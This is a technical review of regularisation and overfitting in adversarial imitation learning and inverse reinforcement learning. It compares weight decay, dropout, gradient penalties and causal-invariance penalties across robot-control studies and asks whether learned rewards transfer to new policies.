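It is also unclear whether AIRL's reward had a wrong optimum or gave weak guidance, because Szot and colleagues didn't report a longer run for this task. The training settings may have made the gap look larger. New policies trained on BC-IRL's reward used a constant learning rate of 0.0003, whereas those trained on AIRL's reward used a rate that started at 0.0001 and decayed, so the AIRL policies may have learned more slowly.

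Results can also depend heavily on optimisation. Szot and colleagues tested AIRL on goals from the 0.25-metre cube that were outside the demonstrated region. The old policy succeeded 74% of the time without further training. When they continued training it on AIRL's frozen reward, its success rate dropped to 5%, but new policies trained from scratch on that reward almost always succeeded. A wrong optimum can't easily explain the drop, since the same reward produced both results.

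The third task used a robot with three fingers, each of which had to reach its own target without getting in the way of the others. The learner had only one demonstration. On the original start, the final distance was 0.002 for BC-IRL and 0.007 for AIRL, averaged over five seeds. On new starts, it was about 0.006 for BC-IRL and 0.012 for AIRL, and it barely changed as Szot and colleagues increased the variation in the starts fivefold. Because BC-IRL was already more accurate on the original start, this experiment is weak evidence about which reward generalises better.

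### Overfitting to the learner's own behaviour

A reward network can also overfit to the half of its training data that comes from the learner's policy. In an appendix to their 2017 paper, Fu and colleagues warn that rewards from the end of training are hard to optimise from scratch because they "overfit to samples from the current iteration". As the policy improves, the discriminator's training data no longer includes clumsy behaviour, so the discriminator may stop giving that behaviour a low reward. To reduce the problem, they added samples from the previous 20 iterations to the training data.

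Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, tested for forgetting directly. They trained GAIL on a simulated running robot and saved the discriminator every five iterations. They also trained a policy on the true reward, recorded its behaviour as it went from poor to good, and scored these recordings with the saved discriminators. The early discriminators recognised poor behaviour well, but the final one gave poor behaviour a higher reward than good behaviour, so it would mislead a new policy from the start. This is worse than the flat region around AIRL's X, where the reward gives no direction.

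Their remedy averages the discriminators saved during training and penalises information about the next state in the discriminator's inputs. They then varied gravity in four simulated robot tasks and measured how often the learned and true rewards agreed on whether a policy update was an improvement. The two agreed on 91% to 94% of updates with their method, 29% to 61% with state-only AIRL and 26% to 70% with GAIL. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because they judged each reward on the policy it was training. When a policy isn't improving, small changes in its performance are mostly noise, and even a decent reward may disagree with the true one about them.

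Forgetting can ruin a learned reward even when the environment stays the same. In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) gave a GAIL-style learner 100 expert trajectories, then trained new policies on its final reward in the original environment. The new policies had a negative true return on the simulated ant and stopped improving well below the expert's level on the other robots. The discriminator already had a gradient penalty, which limits how fast its output can change with its input, but this regulariser was not enough to make the reward reusable.

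Sapora and colleagues then tried several changes and measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards on the ant, over the states that the learner visited. With five policies and five discriminators, the correlation was 0.14. Restarting the policies at random during training raised it to 0.63, and keeping all past trajectories in the training data raised it to 0.43. Both changes keep examples of unskilled behaviour in the discriminator's training data. A larger reward network lowered the correlation to −0.02, which suggests that the original network was not too small.

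They also found a way to make a learned reward guide training better without changing which policies are best under it. After learning a reward, they added a shaping term and searched for the version that made new policies learn fastest under the learned reward. On the ant, the combined method scored thousands of points higher than the plain IRL reward. Adding the shaping term improved on the unshaped reward produced with restarts and the other changes, and that part of the gain must come from better guidance. The search tests 64 candidates in each of 300 generations, or 19,200 partial training runs, so it is practical only where simulation takes little compute.

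The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm may also explain some reported failures. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) respond to several studies in which AIRL transferred poorly when SAC trained the policy. SAC adds a bonus for random behaviour, and they argue that this leaves a term in the learned reward that depends on the old dynamics. They recommend PPO for learning the reward and SAC for training the new policy. But their proof assumes an expert who receives no such bonus, and the extra term is zero if that expert always takes the same action in a given state.

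*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends the same combination for more practical reasons. PPO learns only from the current policy's data, which keeps reward learning stable, while SAC reuses old data and so needs fewer steps to train a new policy. Szot and colleagues used PPO for both stages, so learning the reward with SAC can't explain their results. But a new policy trained with SAC on AIRL's X-shaped reward might have found the goal in fewer than 15 million steps.

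## The large study of weight decay and dropout in adversarial imitation

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) is the most extensive test of weight decay and dropout on a learned reward. The team trained more than 500,000 agents and varied over 50 design choices, including how to regularise the discriminator. Weight decay and dropout worked about as well as the gradient penalty, a regulariser designed for adversarial training. This surprised the team, who had not seen either used with adversarial imitation before.

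### Tasks, demonstrations and scores

The study's ten tasks came from eight simulated environments. Five environments had a robot that walks or runs (a hopper, a two-legged walker, a half-cheetah, an ant or a humanoid). In the other three, a five-fingered hand had to turn a pen, open a door or hammer in a nail. A reinforcement learning agent supplied demonstrations for all eight environments. People also supplied demonstrations for the door and the hammer, and these counted as two more tasks.

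The learner got 11 trajectories per task, thinned to every 20th state-action pair. A full episode for a walking robot lasts 1,000 steps, so about 550 pairs remain, few enough for a network to memorise. A discriminator that has memorised them can identify the policy's data almost perfectly, and its reward then no longer guides the policy. Under GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), a clumsy action with D = 0.0001 gets a reward of 0.0001 and a much better one with D = 0.001 gets 0.001, so the two rewards are practically the same.

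Orsini and colleagues compared regularisers across randomly drawn configurations, rather than swapping them in and out of one good configuration. They first drew 12,083 configurations per task, varying 57 settings. Then they removed the clearly poor options and drew another 25,334 per task from the narrower ranges. Each configuration used one of seven regularisers or none, so in the second search each of these eight choices appeared in roughly 3,200 configurations per task, alongside many different network sizes, learning rates and reinforcement learning algorithms.

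An agent's score was its true return, averaged over ten checks during training and rescaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1. This average favours fast learners. An agent that scores 0 at the first five checks and 1 at the last five gets 0.5, while one that scores 0 at the first check and 0.7 at the other nine gets 0.63.

The team compared regularisers by the 95th percentile of each one's scores. A random configuration has a 5% chance of beating that percentile, so 13 of them all fall short with probability 0.95¹³, or 51%. The percentile is therefore roughly the score to expect from the best of 13 random configurations. Trying 13 is realistic, but identifying the best one requires the true return. Hussenot and colleagues found that selecting settings with substitutes for the true return led to much worse choices on robot-hand tasks, so the results for the hand are probably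 optimistic.

### The seven regularisers

- A *gradient penalty* adds a cost when the slope of the discriminator's output differs from a target of 0 or 1, measured at random points between expert data and policy data.
- *Spectral normalisation* divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value (the most it can stretch any input), as *Gradient Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) describes.
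- *Mixup* trains the discriminator on blends of expert and policy data, with the labels blended in the same proportions.
- *PUGAIL* treats the policy's data as a mixture of good and bad examples instead of labelling all of it as bad.
- An *entropy bonus* lowers the discriminator's loss when its output is close to 0.5.
- *Dropout* randomly removes some of the discriminator's inputs and hidden units.
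- *Weight decay* shrinks the discriminator's weights at every step, here through AdamW, a variant of the common Adam optimiser.

Gradient penalties and spectral normalisation are *Lipschitz regularisers*, which means that they limit how fast the output can change with the input. Spectral normalisation had no strength to tune in this study. For the others, the search covered these values:

| Regulariser | Values tried | Best value |
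|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty, strength | 0.1 to 10 | 1 |
| Mixup, blending parameter | 0.1 to 1 | 1 |
| PUGAIL, assumed share of good examples | 0.25 to 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Entropy bonus, strength | 0.0003 to 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Dropout, inputs | 0% to 75% | 50% |
| Dropout, hidden units | 25% to 75% | 75% |
| Weight decay, coefficient | 0.3 to 30 | 10 |

For Mixup, PUGAIL and dropout on hidden units, the best value was the largest one tried, so the study may understate how well these three can work.

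### Which regularisers worked

Spectral normalisation did best on average over the ten tasks. Gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay tied, only slightly behind. The ranking was the same when Orsini and colleagues compared the regularisers at their best strengths instead of random ones.

The benefit depended heavily on the task. In a further experiment, the team trained 30 agents for each combination of regulariser and task, retuning only the discriminator's learning rate and the scaling of its inputs and keeping every other setting at its best value. On the half-cheetah, hopper, walker and ant, agents did excellently without a regulariser, and adding one helped little or not at all. Regularisation mattered on the humanoid and the robot hand. Where it helped, several regularisers usually did about equally well.

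The humanoid was generally harder to train well. In the second search, its 95th-percentile score over all configurations was 0.53, compared with 0.72 to 0.98 for the other four walking robots. Earlier papers had often used only the easy robots, where even a very good regulariser can improve the score only a little.

These scores don't show why a regulariser helped. It may have stopped the discriminator from memorising its 550 expert pairs, which is overfitting in the supervised sense, or it may only have kept the discriminator from becoming too accurate. Even a discriminator that classified fresh expert data perfectly would give the policy the same flat, useless reward, so a regulariser could help without any overfitting.

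### How strong the best settings were

The best dropout rates were high, at 50% for inputs and 75% for hidden units. The best discriminator had a single layer of 64 hidden units, so a rate of 75% leaves an average of 16 active. Dropping inputs as well as hidden units was important for good results.

The effect of the weight decay coefficient of 10, which is 1,000 times a common default of 0.01, depends on how the optimiser uses it. *How to jointly tune learning rate and weight decay for AdamW* (2024) explains the two conventions. In the original AdamW with a constant schedule, each step multiplies a weight by 1 − λ before the gradient correction, where λ is the coefficient. In the versions most people use, each step multiplies it by 1 − αλ, where α is the learning rate.

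Orsini and colleagues used AdamW from the software library Optax, whose documentation gives the second formula. Arithmetic also supports this reading, since under the first formula a coefficient of 10 would multiply every weight by −9 at each step, and training would diverge immediately.

With weight decay, the best learning rate for the discriminator was 0.00003. Each step therefore shrinks every weight by

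0.00003 × 10 = 0.0003,

or 0.03%. With no gradient to oppose it, the decay would halve a weight in about 2,300 steps. For comparison, MosaicML's *DecoupledAdamW* follows the first convention with a default coefficient of 0.00001. That equals the usual 0.01 multiplied by a learning rate of 0.001. Measured by shrinkage per step, the best setting was about 30 times stronger than ordinary AdamW defaults, not 1,000 times.

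Shrinkage per step understates the effect of weight decay, though, because the learning rate also scales the gradient step that opposes the decay. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so a weight whose gradient always points the same way moves by about α per step. Decay cancels that movement when αλw = α, or w = 1/λ, whatever the learning rate. A coefficient of 10 therefore keeps weights from settling much above 0.1. A coefficient of 0.01 raises that limit to 100, which is far too high to matter.

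A ceiling of 0.1 on the weights also limits the slope of the reward. In a network with 64 hidden ReLU units and no weight larger than 0.1, changing any single input by 1 changes the output by at most 64 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64. At this strength, weight decay works much like a Lipschitz regulariser, which could explain why it performed about as well as a gradient penalty. The lowest coefficient in the search was 0.3, so the study provides no evidence that weight decay at its usual strength would help.

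(AdamW's decay is also not quite the L2 penalty of the theory. Adam would rescale the gradient of an L2 penalty along with the rest of the loss, and AdamW avoids this by applying the decay separately.)

### Learning rates and input scaling

With no regulariser, the best learning rate for the discriminator was 0.000001, which is 100 to 300 times lower than the best rates for the policy. It was the lowest rate in the main search, and even lower rates did no better in a follow-up search. PUGAIL and the entropy bonus, which change the loss but not the network, also needed this low rate. The other five regularisers each worked about equally well over a wide range of rates.

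Orsini and colleagues suspect that a very low learning rate is itself a regulariser. This is plausible because Adam usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight needs around 100,000 steps to change by 0.1, so the discriminator can't quickly memorise the expert's data while the policy is still learning to stand up.

The search drew the discriminator's learning rate evenly from six values, so only about a sixth of the unregularised configurations in the main comparison had the rate that suited them. Part of the advantage of weight decay and dropout is that they work without a carefully chosen learning rate. This helps anyone with a small tuning budget, but it doesn't mean they score higher when everything is well tuned.

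In some environments, such as the ant, the results for each regulariser also depended strongly on *observation normalisation*, which shifts and rescales every input to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This is probably because these regularisers depend on units, as weight decay did in the hallway example. A slope limit of 1 per metre is a different constraint from a limit of 1 per standard deviation. The study divided each input by its standard deviation or by 0.001, whichever was larger, so normalisation could magnify a nearly constant input up to a thousandfold. Normalisation greatly improved the scores on some tasks and lowered them on others, so there is no safe default.

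### Human demonstrations

The door and hammer tasks had demonstrations from both people and a trained agent, so the two sources can be compared directly. With human demonstrations, regularisers helped more, and discriminators did better with fewer hidden units and lower learning rates. Orsini and colleagues conclude that the quirks of human behaviour are easier to overfit than those of a trained policy. Spectral normalisation was among the best regularisers on every other task that needed one, but PUGAIL beat it on door and hammer.

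Human data differ from artificial data. People pause to think, so the most common action in some states is to do nothing. They may react to things that the recorded state leaves out. They also chose when to stop, so their demonstrations varied in length, and some were longer than the agent's fixed 200 steps. The agent may therefore be unable to match the human data exactly, even with a good discriminator.

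The best reward formula also depended on the source of the demonstrations. AIRL's worked best with artificial experts, and GAIL's worked best with people. The team's explanation is that AIRL's formula penalizes the policy without limit for visiting states that the expert never visits, while GAIL's penalty is bounded and therefore milder when the policy cannot match the expert exactly.

True return is also a poorer measure of imitation on these two tasks. In the second search, the best agent trained on human door demonstrations scored 3.73, where 1 is the human level. That is a raw return of about 3,120, higher than the artificial expert's 2,882. The best agent on the hammer task scored 5.55. Agents that outperform their demonstrators by this much are not copying them closely. Some of the human hammer demonstrations also had low returns and may have been failures. A regulariser could therefore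 raise the score on these tasks by making the imitation looser. Two environments are also a weak basis for general claims about human data, as Orsini and colleagues acknowledge.

### Is a Lipschitz regulariser necessary?

A year earlier, Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020) had reached a much stricter conclusion in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, arguing that a gradient penalty is both necessary and sufficient for near-expert results in their setting when the policy learns *off-policy*. Off-policy algorithms such as SAC learn from stored data that older versions of the policy collected. PPO is mostly *on-policy*.

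The experiments used six simulated robots and at most 10 demonstrations, again keeping only every 20th step. Without a gradient penalty, the off-policy agents learned almost nothing. Spectral normalisation alone helped slightly. Combining it with label smoothing, which replaces the expert's label of 1 with a random number between 0.7 and 1.2, helped considerably more but left the agents far below the expert. With a gradient penalty, the agents came close to the expert's level, and adding the other techniques made little difference.

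Blondé and colleagues trace this to the discriminator, which gives high rewards in narrow peaks around the demonstrated pairs when it overfits. An off-policy algorithm of this kind trains a *critic*, a network that estimates long-run value partly from its own estimate for the next state, so a peak in the reward becomes a peak in the estimated value. Training then moves the policy toward that peak. Their on-policy method instead summed rewards over long stretches of actual behaviour, which smooths out the peaks. The on-policy results fit this account, because those agents reached top performance without a gradient penalty. They reached it sooner without the penalty on the ant and the half-cheetah, although the penalty gave the best result on the humanoid.

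The agents in Orsini and colleagues' second search were also all off-policy, yet they did excellently on the half-cheetah, hopper, walker and ant without any regulariser. The two studies most likely disagree because they tuned their agents differently. Blondé and colleagues kept the other settings fixed when they compared regularisers. An unregularised discriminator works well at a very low learning rate and much worse at higher ones, so an experiment that fixes one higher rate will make a regulariser look essential. The difference in tuning could also explain why spectral normalisation on its own did poorly in one study and best of all in the other. The two studies largely agree on the humanoid, where both found that regularisation matters.

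In a later version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues reply that weight decay and dropout also limit slopes, though less directly, so their success supports the case for a smooth reward. Weight decay with a coefficient of 10 does limit slopes, because it caps the weights at 0.1. The argument for dropout is weaker. They cite a result that dropout at rate r multiplies each layer's maximum slope by 1 − r, but that factor comes from an older form of dropout that scales the weights down after training. If the network instead scales up the surviving values during training, the factor disappears, and any smoothing has to come from the learned weights.

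Their reply also leaves out the agents that succeeded with no regulariser. Perhaps a very low learning rate also keeps the reward smooth. A smooth reward would then be necessary, and a gradient penalty would be only one of several ways to get it. Testing this would require measuring the slopes of those unregularised discriminators.

Some later evidence supports the distinction between off-policy and on-policy learning. Most clearly, *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) reports that regularising the discriminator raised true returns with both PPO (on-policy) and SAC (off-policy), but much more with SAC. However, it reports each penalty only at a strength of 50, so careful tuning might again narrow the gap.

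Making the reward smoother can also make imitation worse. *DecompGAIL* (2025) describes experiments in which simulated road users learn realistic traffic behaviour. Gradient penalties modestly improved the baseline, whose discriminator reacted to irrelevant interactions between other road users, but they made the paper's improved method less realistic overall. Collisions and leaving the road are abrupt events, and a discriminator with limited slopes has trouble telling a near miss from a crash. Strong enough weight decay should carry the same risk, since it also limits slopes.

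### Practice since 2021

Lipschitz regularisers remain common. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use a gradient penalty by default. *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning* (2023) and *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) report steadier training with spectral normalisation. *C-GAIL* (2024) instead adds a term from control theory to the discriminator's loss to push training towards its equilibrium.

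Papers occasionally use weight decay. *PMP* (2023), which trains simulated characters to move naturally, combines it with a gradient penalty to keep the discriminators from overfitting a limited set of reference motions. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* doesn't use an L2 penalty on the weights for its simulated results, but reports that the penalty appeared to stabilise training on a real robot. The paper describes this as an observation, not a rigorous test.

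None of this replicates the 2021 search, so the evidence that weight decay and dropout can match a gradient penalty still comes mainly from one study, though a very large one.

### The reward after training

The study's main limitation is that it measured only the true return of policies trained alongside their discriminators. Orsini and colleagues didn't freeze a discriminator and train a new policy on it, so their results are evidence about imitation during training, but not about whether weight decay or dropout makes the finished reward more robust.

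The best configuration in the search used neither AIRL's shaping correction nor its log π term. The shaping correction made little difference to the scores, and the log π term lowered them, mostly because it worked badly with SAC. Orsini and colleagues point out that Fu and colleagues had introduced both to recover a transferable reward, not to speed up imitation.

The discriminator did best when it drew the policy's examples from as large a store of past behaviour as possible, which might also have made its reward more useful once frozen. Suppose the final policy matches the expert perfectly but accounts for only a tenth of that store. A pair that only the expert and the final policy visit then gets D = 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91, instead of the 0.5 it would get if all the examples came from the final policy. Clumsy early behaviour still gets a low score. Sapora and colleagues saw a similar benefit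 when they kept all past trajectories in the training data. It is still unknown whether a regulariser adds anything to this. Orsini and colleagues released their agent's code and raw results with the published version of the paper, so other researchers could find out by training discriminators at the reported best settings, freezing them and running the retraining test.

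## Tests of regularisers on frozen rewards

Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, tested two regularisers for transfer on simulated robots with altered physics. They tested an L2 penalty only in small gridworlds. They focused mainly on their own penalty, which was meant for demonstrations from experts with different habits.

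Suppose four routes lead to a goal. One group of experts took route A 40 times, another took route B 10 times, and a third took route C once. Nobody took route D. Maximum-entropy IRL on the pooled demonstrations reproduces these proportions, so it gives A a reward log 4 (1.39) higher than B's, and B a reward log 10 (2.30) higher than C's. But A, B and C may be equally good, and the proportions may only reflect which experts the experimenter happened to record. Ovinnikov and colleagues call such a pattern a spurious correlation. It can mislead a new policy if, for example, an obstacle later blocks route A.

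More demonstrations in the same proportions would not change these differences, and an L2 penalty only shrinks them. With λ = 0.1 and the loss averaged over the 51 demonstrations, the rewards for A, B, C and D are 1.35, 0.10, −0.67 and −0.78. C's reward is still far below A's and is now barely above that of D, the route nobody took. Weight decay doesn't use information about who took which route, so it can't distinguish a good route with few demonstrators from a bad one.

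### The causal-invariance penalty

Ovinnikov and colleagues keep the groups separate and penalise rewards that fit some groups better than others. They adapted the method from invariant risk minimisation, a technique from supervised learning. It works as follows:

1. Multiply the learned reward by a number ψ, which stays fixed at 1.
2. For each group, calculate how fast the log-likelihood of its demonstrations would change if ψ increased slightly.
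3. Square these slopes, add them up and multiply the total by a strength λ.
4. Train the reward network to lower this penalty together with the usual loss.

Under the maximum-entropy model, a group's slope is the average reward of its demonstrations minus the average reward of paths sampled from the model. The pooled solution above has rewards of 6.69, 5.30 and 3.00 for A, B and C, and 0 for D, which gives the model an average reward of 6.34. The slopes are 0.35 for the first group, −1.04 for the second and −3.34 for the third, and their squares add up to 12.3. A larger ψ would make the first group's demonstrations more likely and the other two groups' less likely. If A, B and C all have a reward of 5, each slope is 0.01 and the penalty is close to zero.

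A reward of zero everywhere also has zero penalty, so the likelihood term must rule it out. When the reward is a weighted sum of learned features, the penalty is the squared distance between a group's average features and the model's average features. The penalty then pushes the network towards features on which the groups agree.

The name comes from the assumption that the causes of a good step are the same in every group, because all the experts are pursuing the same task. Personal preferences vary between groups, so a feature that predicts expert behaviour in one group but not in another is probably a preference. This reasoning only works if the demonstrations have group labels and the groups have different preferences. If every group had taken route A, the penalty would not raise the reward for B.

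In the adversarial version, ψ multiplies the discriminator's output before it is converted to a probability, and each group's slope comes from the classification loss. The penalty is close to zero when the discriminator has memorised every group, so it can't replace a regulariser that limits memorisation. If the discriminator outputs +1 for expert pairs and −1 for policy pairs, the slope is −0.54 and the penalty is 0.29. If it has memorised the data and outputs +10 and −10, the slope is −0.0009 and the penalty is less than a millionth.

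Ovinnikov and colleagues also acknowledge that the best λ depends strongly on the data and the environment, and that they had no automatic way to choose it. They cite researchers who found invariant features overly conservative, so the method may discard useful information along with spurious information.

### An L2 penalty in two gridworlds

In Ovinnikov and colleagues' first gridworld, an agent has to travel from the bottom left corner to the top right, and the true reward is zero almost everywhere. Three groups of experts each took a different path. The researchers trained a small neural network to give each cell a reward, with no regulariser, with an L2 penalty of strength 0.001, or with the causal-invariance penalty at a strength of 0.01 or 0.05. They then compared maps of the learned rewards.

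They describe the reward as overfitting to the expert datasets both without a regulariser and with the L2 penalty. With causal invariance, the reward accounted for all the paths, and the stronger setting gave a clearly better map.

We can conclude little about weight decay in general from this result, because they tried only one strength, and it was weak. In the one-state example with two actions, if the loss is an average over demonstrations that all show the first action, an L2 penalty of 0.001 still lets the learner give that action a probability of 99.5%. That example has a single weight, whereas the gridworld reward came from a network, so the numbers don't carry over exactly. But a fair comparison would have varied the L2 strength as well.

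The comparison may also combine two changes, the penalty and an equal weighting of groups. The causal-invariance objective averages the likelihood within each group before adding the groups, so a group with one demonstration counts as much as a group with 40. In the four-route example, this weighting makes the rewards for A, B and C identical even without the penalty. If the baselines pooled the demonstrations, as standard IRL does, some of the improvement could come from the weighting. A baseline with equal weights and no penalty would have separated the two effects. The imbalance between groups is also unclear, because the text gives sizes of 40, 10 and 1, while the figure's caption gives 400, 25 and 3.

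The second gridworld avoids the weighting problem because each of the five groups had 50 trajectories. The experts moved from one side to the other at different heights. The reward again overfitted to the observed paths, both without a regulariser and with an L2 penalty of 0.001. A Lipschitz regulariser that penalises the largest singular value of each weight matrix gave a simpler reward, but it lacked the gradual rise towards the goal. The causal-invariance penalty recovered that rise.

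Ovinnikov and colleagues judged the learned rewards in both gridworlds by eye. They suggest that the causal-invariance reward would be easier to reuse if someone added obstacles, but they don't report training a policy in a changed grid. In worlds this small, they could easily have computed the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards.

### New policies on altered robots

The robot experiments do include new policies. A trained policy supplied 10 trajectories for each of five simulated robots, with random noise added to its actions 30% of the time to make the demonstrations more varied. Ovinnikov and colleagues learned rewards with AIRL, GAIL and a version of maximum-entropy IRL, and used SAC to train the policies. They then froze each reward and trained a new policy for a million steps on a robot with altered body mass, joint range, motor range or friction. The table shows the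 true returns for AIRL's rewards when they altered body mass, averaged over five seeds:

| Robot | No regulariser | Lipschitz penalty | Causal invariance | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 ± 1,049 | 1,194 ± 1,583 | 1,880 ± 935 | 3,168 |
| Walker | −3 ± 1 | 3,388 ± 1,586 | 4,163 ± 517 | 3,565 |
| Hopper | 78 ± 88 | 3,383 ± 234 | 3,335 ± 222 | 3,120 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,046 ± 461 | 4,389 ± 727 | 4,478 ± 533 | 4,341 |
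| Humanoid | 4,452 ± 1,759 | 1,789 ± 1,643 | 5,108 ± 119 | 4,774 |

The paper has similar tables for the other alterations and reward-learning algorithms, which makes 60 comparisons in all. Causal invariance had a higher average return than no regulariser in 58 of them, and than the Lipschitz penalty in 57. The Lipschitz penalty had a higher average return than no regulariser in 41. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the comparisons share demonstrations and probably reuse the same frozen rewards.

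The Lipschitz column is more relevant to weight decay than the causal-invariance column, because strong weight decay also limits the slope of the learned reward. With AIRL, the Lipschitz penalty turned useless rewards into good ones on the walker and the hopper and doubled the return on the half-cheetah. On the humanoid, it lowered the return in all four kinds of test, by a large margin in three of them. On the ant, it helped when the body mass changed and hurt in the other three tests.

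This is almost the reverse of the pattern in Orsini and colleagues' study of imitation, where regularisation mattered on the humanoid but made little difference on the walker, hopper and half-cheetah. The studies differ in many other ways, so the contrast may have several causes, but it is still a reason not to assume that a regulariser that helps imitation on a task will also improve the frozen reward there.

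The same paper contains more direct evidence that the two effects can differ. Ovinnikov and colleagues also measured true returns during the adversarial training that produced the rewards, and found that causal invariance had no significant effect at that stage. Anyone who compared the regularisers by imitation scores alone would have missed the benefit that appeared with new policies. (*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, from 2023, did report higher returns during training, so the lack of an effect may depend on the set-up.)

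### How much of the improvement is real

The ant results are too noisy to support a firm conclusion. If the errors in the table are standard deviations over the five seeds, the Lipschitz penalty's gain of 613 has a standard error of about 850, and causal invariance's gain of 1,300 has one of about 630.

Ovinnikov and colleagues chose the penalty strengths separately for each robot, apparently by test score, which makes the gains look larger. They tried four strengths of the causal invariance penalty (0.1 to 100) and two of the Lipschitz penalty (1 and 10). Even if strength had no effect, the best of four results would be about one standard error above average, and the best of two about half a standard error above. This could account for several hundred points on the ant, but not for the walker's rise in return from −3 to over 3,000. Their description doesn't make clear whether some agents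 had both penalties at once.

The unregularised rewards may have failed on the hopper and walker for a simpler reason than overfitting. Returns this close to zero suggest that the robots fell over almost immediately. A fall ends the episode on these robots, so a learned reward that is negative at most steps makes falling a good strategy. With a reward of −0.1 per step and γ = 0.99, falling after 10 steps gives a discounted return of about −1, while staying upright gives about −10. A regulariser that only shifted all the rewards upwards would then greatly improve the score without improving how the reward ranks different ways of running. Adding a constant to the unregularised rewards and training new policies would test this explanation. The unregularised reward did much better on the half-cheetah, which can't end its episode by falling.

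Using SAC to learn the rewards may also have weakened the baselines, if Zhang and colleagues are right that SAC makes AIRL transfer poorly. The tables contain no scores for new policies on unaltered robots, so it is unclear how much of the harm came from freezing the reward and how much from changing the dynamics.

It is also unclear why causal invariance helped on the robots. The theory concerns experts with different preferences, but these demonstrations varied because of random noise in a trained policy's actions. The penalty may have taught the discriminator to ignore the noise, or it may have acted as a more general regulariser. Another experiment used the same noisy demonstrations in a simulated moon landing, where the new policies faced altered gravity, wind or turbulence. With a causal-invariance strength of 100, they learned faster and reached higher returns than with the Lipschitz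 penalty or no regulariser, but this result was again for one selected strength.

### Restricting what the discriminator can use

Giving a discriminator less information can also reduce overfitting. *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (2018) introduced an early way to do this, by limiting the mutual information between the discriminator's input and its internal representation. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

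The usual way to build such a bottleneck is to add noise. The network converts each input into a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every number in a short code, draws the code at random from those normal distributions, and classifies the input from the code alone. A penalty measures how far the distributions are from a standard normal distribution. For each number in the code, it is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²).

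An input encoded with μ = 0 and σ = 1 has a penalty of zero, but its code carries no information about it. If the network uses μ = 2 for expert pairs, μ = −2 for policy pairs and σ = 0.5 for both, it can separate the two almost perfectly, at a penalty of 2.32 per pair. A limit below 2.32 forces the codes to overlap, which keeps the discriminator from becoming too accurate. The limit also encourages the network to encode the most useful differences and ignore incidental ones.

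Like dropout, the bottleneck adds noise inside the network during training. The researcher sets dropout's noise level in advance, while a bottleneck learns how much noise to add to each part of the code. The 2018 paper reports that combining its bottleneck with AIRL produced simple rewards, and that new policies could be trained on them in new settings. This makes it more plausible that noise in a reward network can help transfer, but dropout could still behave differently, because it removes useful and useless information at the same rate.

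*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds a quantity called empowerment to adversarial training. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. The paper reports significantly better results than earlier IRL algorithms when the environment's dynamics or structure changed. This result is only distantly related to weight decay, because empowerment concerns the agent's control over its environment rather than the capacity of the reward network.

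One can also compress the inputs before reward learning. Maathuis (2020), in *On the Scalability of Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning in High-Dimensional State Spaces*, a master's thesis from Groningen, applied AIRL to three video games. With 20 demonstrations and images of 80 by 80 pixels, the discriminator can memorise many accidental details. Maathuis therefore trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and then reconstruct the image from it, and gave the discriminator the codes instead of the images. One autoencoder used a discrete code of 800 bits.

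The results varied by game:

- In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, the agent scored about 21 with the discrete code and at most 9 with raw pixels. The policy that supplied the demonstrations scored 32.6.
- In Catcher, where the player catches a falling ball, raw pixels worked best.
- In Pong, every version failed.

Reducing the number of inputs alone was not enough. An ordinary autoencoder did worse than raw pixels in Freeway, and its reconstructions sometimes misplaced or lost objects. The discrete code preserved the images better. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compression, because the reward network was convolutional for raw pixels and simpler for codes.

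Maathuis scored the policies trained alongside the rewards, so the thesis contains no evidence about frozen rewards. The best Freeway agent moved forward as fast as it could and never learned to avoid the cars. If its reward encourages little more than moving forward, a new agent trained on it would probably do poorly in a game where collisions matter more.

### Adding noise to the policy's actions

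Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-AIRL*, address overfitting to the learner's own behaviour. Their method trains the policy partly by copying the expert's actions directly, so the policy soon performs well. The discriminator is then trained on few bad actions and may overfit to small differences between the policy's good behaviour and the expert's.

To prevent this, they add random noise to the policy's actions before passing them to the discriminator. The noise is strong at the start of each batch of data and weak at the end, so every batch ranges from poor actions to nearly unchanged ones. This resembles the replay of old trajectories that helped Sapora and colleagues, but it covers fewer situations. Because the policy never carries out the noisy actions, the discriminator receives poor actions in the states that a good policy visits, but no data from the states that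 poor actions lead to. A new policy trained on the frozen reward will start in those states.

Silue and colleagues trained new agents on the finished rewards, with 10 runs per method. On six standard control tasks, agents trained on the hybrid method's rewards did at least as well as agents trained on AIRL's rewards. In MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth to build enough speed to climb a hill. AIRL's reward favoured pushing right almost everywhere, so the agent never learned to rock. The hybrid reward favoured different actions in different situations, and the agent trained on it reached the goal.

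The difference was largest in a two-player form of poker. The demonstrations came from a collection of online games with over a million state-action pairs, so a lack of data is very unlikely to explain AIRL's poor result. Silue and colleagues trained agents on the learned rewards and had them play against an agent trained on actual winnings. The agent with the hybrid reward won 96 ± 14 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand, while the agent with AIRL's reward lost 693 ± 34. Professional players regard a margin of 50 as sizable.

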